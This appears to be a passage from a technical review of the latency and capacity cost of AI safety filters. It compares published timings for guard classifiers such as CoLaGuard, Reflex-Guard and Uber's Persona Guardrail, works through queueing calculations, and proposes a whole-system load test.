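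OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) reports that the same filter had elevated error rates for about 36 hours in November 2025. The filter also has its own rate limits. In the forum thread *Content Moderation API throwing Internal Server Errors*, developers describe hitting unexpected limits after OpenAI introduced a new moderation model. A product can therefore stall because it runs out of quota for the filter, even when it has plenty left for its main model.

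Other failures were unrelated to load. The transcription company AssemblyAI reports in *Pre-recorded STT requests that include Content Moderation failing* (2026) that a configuration change on 6 April 2026 caused every recorded-audio job with content safety switched on to fail for almost two hours. A week earlier, Azure had begun to reject one customer's requests to all models because of an invalid filter policy, according to Khazraie Zamanpour's *Your request contains invalid content filter policy* (2026).

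Among cloud providers, Microsoft acknowledges most clearly that a working filter slows answers. Its Azure documentation says the content filter increases latency and suggests that customers with low-risk uses might consider turning it off, which requires Microsoft's approval. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a guide for developers, describes answers that arrive slowly and in large chunks, and passes on users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter. That advice suggests that Azure is buffering text until the filter has checked it, which would delay answers even on an idle system. Microsoft promises "significant latency improvements" from the asynchronous filter but doesn't publish how many milliseconds either version adds at any level of load.

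## What published evaluations of safety filters measure

Most developers of safety filters publish some measure of overhead, but few measure it while other requests compete for the same machines. The published evidence comes in four kinds.

- Computation is the number of operations or tokens that a filter needs.
- Isolated latency is the time a check takes when no other traffic competes for the machine.
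- A filter load test measures the filter's own latency as more requests per second reach it.
- A whole-system test measures the latency and throughput of the protected model with and without the filter, on the same total hardware, as the load rises.

Only a test of the whole system shows directly whether a filter makes other users wait. A load test of the filter alone can reveal a queue at the filter, but not a slowdown in the model. Measurements of computation, or of latency in isolation, don't include queueing, so a reader has to estimate the delay with a formula and guess how busy the machines are.

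### Six filters from 2025 and 2026

Some classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them more accurate but slower. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) presents CoLaGuard, which replaces the written reasoning with six steps of internal computation. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in which the number of steps varies with the text.

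*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and feeds these to a simple classifier, without using any large models. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) covers images and audio as well as text. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a cascade for Chinese legal and compliance questions, with a small classifier on a CPU and a larger one on a Huawei AI accelerator. The table compares these five filters with Uber's Persona Guardrail.

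| Filter | Published time per check | Test conditions | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALGUARD (Liu and colleagues) | 27 to 57 ms, depending on model size | Batches of eight, no arrival rate | Isolated latency |
| CoLaGuard (Sai and colleagues) | 342 ms, 12.9 times as fast as a reasoning classifier | One H100 GPU, no arrival rate | Isolated latency |
| Reflex-Guard (Ahmed and colleagues) | 38 ms for the components; 53 ms mean and 326 ms 99th percentile for the whole check | 100 prompts, one at a time, on a small GPU | Isolated latency |
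| Protect (Avinash and colleagues) | 65 ms median and 77 ms 99th percentile to a text label | 1,024 texts, no arrival rate | Isolated latency |
| COGNIT-Guard (Chen) | 42 ms mean | 130 queries, one after another | Isolated latency |
| Persona Guardrail (Pal and colleagues) | 19 to 25 ms median; 57 to 61 ms 90th percentile | 5 to 50 requests per second on one accelerator | Filter load test |

Several of these developers had busy services in mind. Sai and colleagues object that written reasoning makes a filter impractical for "high-throughput deployment", and Avinash and colleagues write that companies need reliable performance under load. But their published tests include no request rate. Chen deliberately excluded queues to measure the cascade "without client-queue distortion". This is the right way to find the service time, which is necessary for any queueing calculation.

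### The same filter timed by different teams

Isolated latency is also hard to compare between papers. Five filters appear in more than one of them, with very different average times.

| Filter | Sai and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Avinash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion parameters | 4,408 ms | 792 ms | – |
| CoLaGuard, 8 billion | 342 ms | 59 ms | – |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 111 ms | 29 ms | – |
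| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | – | 62 ms | 31 ms |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | – | 74 ms | 26 ms |

GuardReasoner, the reasoning classifier both teams used for comparison, generates about 285 tokens per check. That works out to 15 milliseconds per token in Sai and colleagues' test, which is plausible for a model handling one text at a time. The figure for Liu and colleagues' test is 2.8 milliseconds, less than the 4.8 milliseconds an H100 needs just to read the weights of a model this size.

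Liu and colleagues ran the filters in batches of eight and report the "time per input", which is probably the batch time divided by eight. If so, the largest version of REALGUARD takes about 455 milliseconds to finish a batch, and the result for each of the eight texts takes that long. The published 57 milliseconds would then describe throughput, about 18 texts per second, rather than how long a user waits.

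Differences in output length explain part of the gap for WildGuard. Avinash and colleagues stopped every filter after two tokens, while WildGuard generated about 21 tokens in Liu and colleagues' test.

Comparisons within a single test are more dependable. CoLaGuard was 12.9 times as fast as GuardReasoner in one paper and 13.5 times as fast in the other, but GuardReasoner is unusually slow. Sai and colleagues also timed Llama Guard 3, a classifier that gives its verdict directly, and found that CoLaGuard took about three times as long. But CoLaGuard was more accurate. On F1, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, it scored 83.8 and Llama Guard 3 scored 75.6.

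Times can also differ a great deal within one paper. The model Pal and colleagues picked for Uber's filter had a median time of 95 milliseconds when they were comparing models, but the median was 19 milliseconds at the lowest rate in their load test. They credit a new serving system with a reduction of about 30%, which isn't enough to explain the difference.

### How isolated latency can mislead about capacity

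Protect gives its verdict first and then generates an explanation. The service can act on the verdict after an average of 67 milliseconds for text, but the explanation isn't complete until 667 milliseconds. Avinash and colleagues present this as a way to keep explanations from delaying users, and it works on an idle machine. But the GPU still has to generate the explanation, so a server that handled one text at a time could check 15 texts per second without explanations and only 1.5 with them. Batching would raise both numbers, but the explanations would still take up room in the batch long after the verdict.

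Model size can also matter more under load than in an isolated test. CoLaGuard has 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions. The larger one needs more than twice as much arithmetic but took only 7% longer per check. The extra arithmetic adds little time on a lightly used GPU, but on a server that batches many long texts, the larger version could use more than twice the capacity.

The two halves of Chen's cascade show how isolated latency can put two designs in the wrong order for a busy service. The CPU classifier checks every query in 38.9 milliseconds on average and passes the uncertain 5% to the accelerator. Handing over a query takes 28.8 milliseconds and the accelerator's check takes 21.8, so the average for the whole cascade is

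0.946 × 38.9 + 0.054 × (38.9 + 28.8 + 21.8) ≈ 41.6 ms.

Sending every query straight to the accelerator would take about 50.6 milliseconds, so the cascade looks faster. But a CPU classifier that handles one query at a time can complete only about 26 per second, while the accelerator can complete 46. At 30 queries per second, the cascade's queue would grow without limit, and the accelerator alone would be about 65% busy. An operator could fix this by running more copies of the CPU classifier, but the average of 41.6 milliseconds gives no hint that it would be necessary. (This calculation assumes that the handover doesn't occupy the accelerator. Chen lists a throughput of 45.9 queries per second for it, which is 1 divided by 21.8 milliseconds and not the result of a load test.)

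The slowest checks in an isolated test deserve more attention than they usually get. Ahmed and colleagues report an "end-to-end" latency of 37.6 milliseconds for Reflex-Guard in their abstract, but this is the sum of its components' times. Timing the whole check also captures data conversion, scheduling delays and pauses to clear unused memory. With the fastest classifier, the whole check has a median latency of 41 milliseconds, a mean of 53 and a 99th percentile of 326. The test used 100 prompts, so the 99th percentile depends on one or two of them.

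Suppose 96% of checks take 41 milliseconds and the other 4% take 326, which roughly matches the published median and mean. If 15 prompts per second arrive at random at a server that handles one at a time, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives an average wait of 206 milliseconds. If every check took the mean time of 52 milliseconds, the average wait would be 96 milliseconds. The slow checks therefore more than double the queueing delay at the same utilisation, and this effect can't be calculated from the median alone.

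### Uber's load test

Some developers test filters under load, not only in isolation. When Pal and colleagues increased the load on Persona Guardrail tenfold, its 90th-percentile latency rose only from 57 to 61 milliseconds, well within their target of 100.

The 99th percentile latency was above 100 milliseconds at 30 requests per second. If Uber's target applied to 99% of checks instead of 90%, the same accelerator's limit would drop from more than 50 requests per second to less than 30.

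Uber's filter is unusually easy to serve quickly. It generates one token per check, and about 93% of its input is instructions shared by many checks, so the server can reuse the stored results. It also rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens before they reach the accelerator. These make up 2.1% of Uber's traffic but would be far more common on a general chat service. The average prompt in Anthropic's Claude.ai sample was almost five times as long as Uber's limit.

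The test also used only one accelerator and left out the network, the application and the agent. Uber checks both the user's message and the agent's answer, so 50 checks per second correspond to about 25 exchanges per second, and the user waits for two checks in each exchange.

A nearly flat curve doesn't show where the filter reaches its limit. In the M/M/1 model, every percentile of the time from arrival to completion rises with utilisation in the same proportion as the average, so two measurements at different rates are enough to calculate the highest rate the server can complete. The published figures give these estimates:

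| Basis of the estimate | Implied limit, in requests per second |
|---|---|
| Median: 19.43 ms at 5 per second, 25.34 ms at 50 | 198 |
| 90th percentile: 57.30 ms and 61.08 ms | 732 |
| 99th percentile: 76.77 ms and 104.15 ms | 176 |
| Accelerator 65% busy at 50 per second | 77 |

Pal and colleagues report that the accelerator's utilisation stayed below 65%. The last row assumes that utilisation was just under 65% at the highest rate and would keep rising in proportion to load.

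The highest estimate is more than nine times the lowest, so the M/M/1 model doesn't describe this server. The filter probably batches requests, and at these rates prompt length may affect latency more than queueing does. The earlier tests of vLLM suggest that a batching server's latency can stay almost as low as an idle server's until it's close to its limit. To find that point for their filter, Pal and colleagues would have had to keep raising the request rate until requests began to pile up.

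### What existing benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks for safety filters mostly measure accuracy, so each developer has to measure speed separately. The nine benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, including ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, are collections of prompts and answers labelled for harm. PAGE, which Pal and colleagues built to test filters for specialised agents, is a similar collection of 2,180 messages. A filter's score on these benchmarks doesn't depend on how long each check takes.

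Ahmed and colleagues propose a single score for both accuracy and speed:

recall in percent / log₂(latency in milliseconds + 1).

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches. The score uses the logarithm of latency, so a filter that slows from 50 to 100 milliseconds loses only 15% of its score. On a server that handles one prompt at a time, the same change would halve the number of prompts it could check per second. The latency is also measured in isolation, so the score doesn't show whether a filter copes with heavy traffic.

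MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI systems, has a suitable load test, but its language model tests in the 2025 rounds ran the models without safety filters. In its server test, requests arrive at random at a fixed average rate, whether or not the system is keeping up. The result is the highest rate at which 99% of requests stay within the latency limits. For Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, the standard limits are 2 seconds for the first token and 200 milliseconds for each later one. Running the same test on the same machines with and without a filter would directly measure the capacity lost to the filter.

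### A draft standard for testing filters

Gaikwad (2026), in *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems*, proposes common rules for measuring language model services, including their filters. Gaikwad distinguishes four things a test can cover:

- the engine that runs the model
- the gateway that handles logins and directs requests to an engine
- the AI firewall that inspects prompts and answers
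- a compound system that carries out a whole task, such as an agent

Gaikwad proposes testing safety filters, also called AI firewalls, on a mixture of harmless and hostile traffic. The tests would measure how long an inspection takes, how much harmful text the filter detects and how often it raises a false alarm. Gaikwad advises against rating a filter in tokens per second, because the engine behind it generates the tokens.

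Testers would also have to state where they start and stop timing. Time to first token includes the network, gateway, firewall, queue and prefill when measured at the user's end, but only the queue and prefill when measured at the engine. The engine measurement excludes content inspection, so it can't be used to judge how much delay the filter adds.

To find the delay that a gateway adds, testers would first measure the engine directly, then send the same workload to the same engine through the gateway and subtract:

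gateway overhead = time to first token through the gateway − time to first token from the engine.

Testers would report both times as well as the difference. The same procedure would suit a safety filter and would come close to a whole-system test, but it keeps only the engine constant, while the total hardware can change. If a filter occupies a GPU that could otherwise serve users, both measurements leave out that GPU, so the difference doesn't include the lost capacity. The difference also depends on the load, so testers would need to repeat both measurements at several request rates.

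The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and submission doesn't imply the IETF's approval. Gaikwad, an independent researcher, published this version in August 2026, and it expires on 10 February 2027. Its intended status is "informational", so it wouldn't become a binding standard even if the IETF published it. It also sets no limits that systems would have to meet.

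### How far the charge of isolated testing holds

For five of the six filters in the first table, published evaluations report only latency measured in isolation. The sixth has a load test of the filter itself, and none of the six has a whole-system test.

The works covered in earlier sections fit the same pattern. Anthropic's papers on Constitutional Classifiers measure computation. *HE-Guardrail*, Undercurrent, *ProbeX* and *ADTGuard* time the protected model with the filter or probe attached, which is more informative than timing a filter alone, but they don't raise the request rate until the service fails. Yu and colleagues' work on reading activations comes closest to a whole-system test. They raised the request rate with and without extraction on the same GPU, but no filter used the activations.

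The criticism that filters are tested in isolation is therefore mostly right for this sample, though Uber's test is an exception. The sample isn't random. Most of its papers advertise speed, so papers that focus on accuracy probably contain even less evidence about load. A filter measured only in isolation could still add almost no delay for other users, so a missing load test isn't evidence of a long delay.

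Companies may know more about their own systems than they have published. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI run filters on very large amounts of traffic, and it would be surprising if they had never tested them under load, but they haven't made such tests public. When a company's announcement calls a filter's overhead "negligible", outsiders can't check whether that refers to the added computation, the delay on an idle machine or the delay at the service's busiest hour.

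### A test that would settle a given case

A whole-system test for one filter, one model and one set of machines needs six things.

1. Every set-up uses the same total hardware. If the filter needs a GPU of its own, the set-up without the filter gets to use that GPU for the model.
2. Requests arrive at times fixed in advance, so that a slow server doesn't reduce its own load.
3. Prompts, answers and conversations have realistic lengths, and the server can reuse a realistic share of each prompt. For a cascade, the share of suspicious requests also has to be realistic, and a second test should triple it.
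4. The request rate rises in steps until every set-up misses the latency target. Each step lasts long enough to show whether the queue has settled or is still growing.
5. The results include the 99th percentile for the first token and for later tokens. Requests that fail, time out or get rejected because of overload count as late, so that failures can't hide delay as they did in the Tor simulations.
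6. The main result is the highest request rate at which each set-up meets the target.

The filter's cost to other users is then

1 − (highest rate with the filter / highest rate without it).

Comparing three set-ups is more informative than comparing two. The first has no filter, the second runs the filter but ignores its verdicts, and the third uses the filter normally. Suppose that eight GPUs can serve 40 requests per second within the target without a filter, 39 when the filter runs but its verdicts are ignored, and 38 when answers have to wait for its verdicts. Running the filter then lowers capacity by 2.5%, and making answers wait lowers it by another 2.5%. An operator could reduce the first loss with a smaller filter and the second by running the check alongside the model. If blocking harmful prompts saves a lot of work, the normal set-up could even serve more requests than the one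 that ignores the verdicts.

Where the filter runs also affects the result. In a test on eight GPUs, reserving one for the filter removes 12.5% of the model's hardware, even if the filter uses that GPU only a tenth of the time. Testers should try the filter both on its own GPU and on the shared ones, then compare the better result with running no filter. For a service with a thousand GPUs, rounding up to a whole GPU hardly matters, so a test on eight would exaggerate how much capacity the service loses by running the filter separately.

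Detecting a loss of 1% or 2% requires many requests. With only 100, as in the Reflex-Guard test, a single slow request can decide whether the 99th percentile meets the target, whereas with 10,000, about 100 requests lie above that percentile. Random bursts of requests can also make one set-up look better than another, so every set-up should receive the same recorded requests at the same times. Repeating the test several times would then show how much the results vary for other reasons.

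Testing ten request rates on three set-ups, with five ten-minute runs of each combination, would take 25 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues needed about 360 GPU-hours to train the largest version of their filter three times. A research group that has enough computing time to train such a filter can usually run this test too, at least if the protected model fits on one machine.
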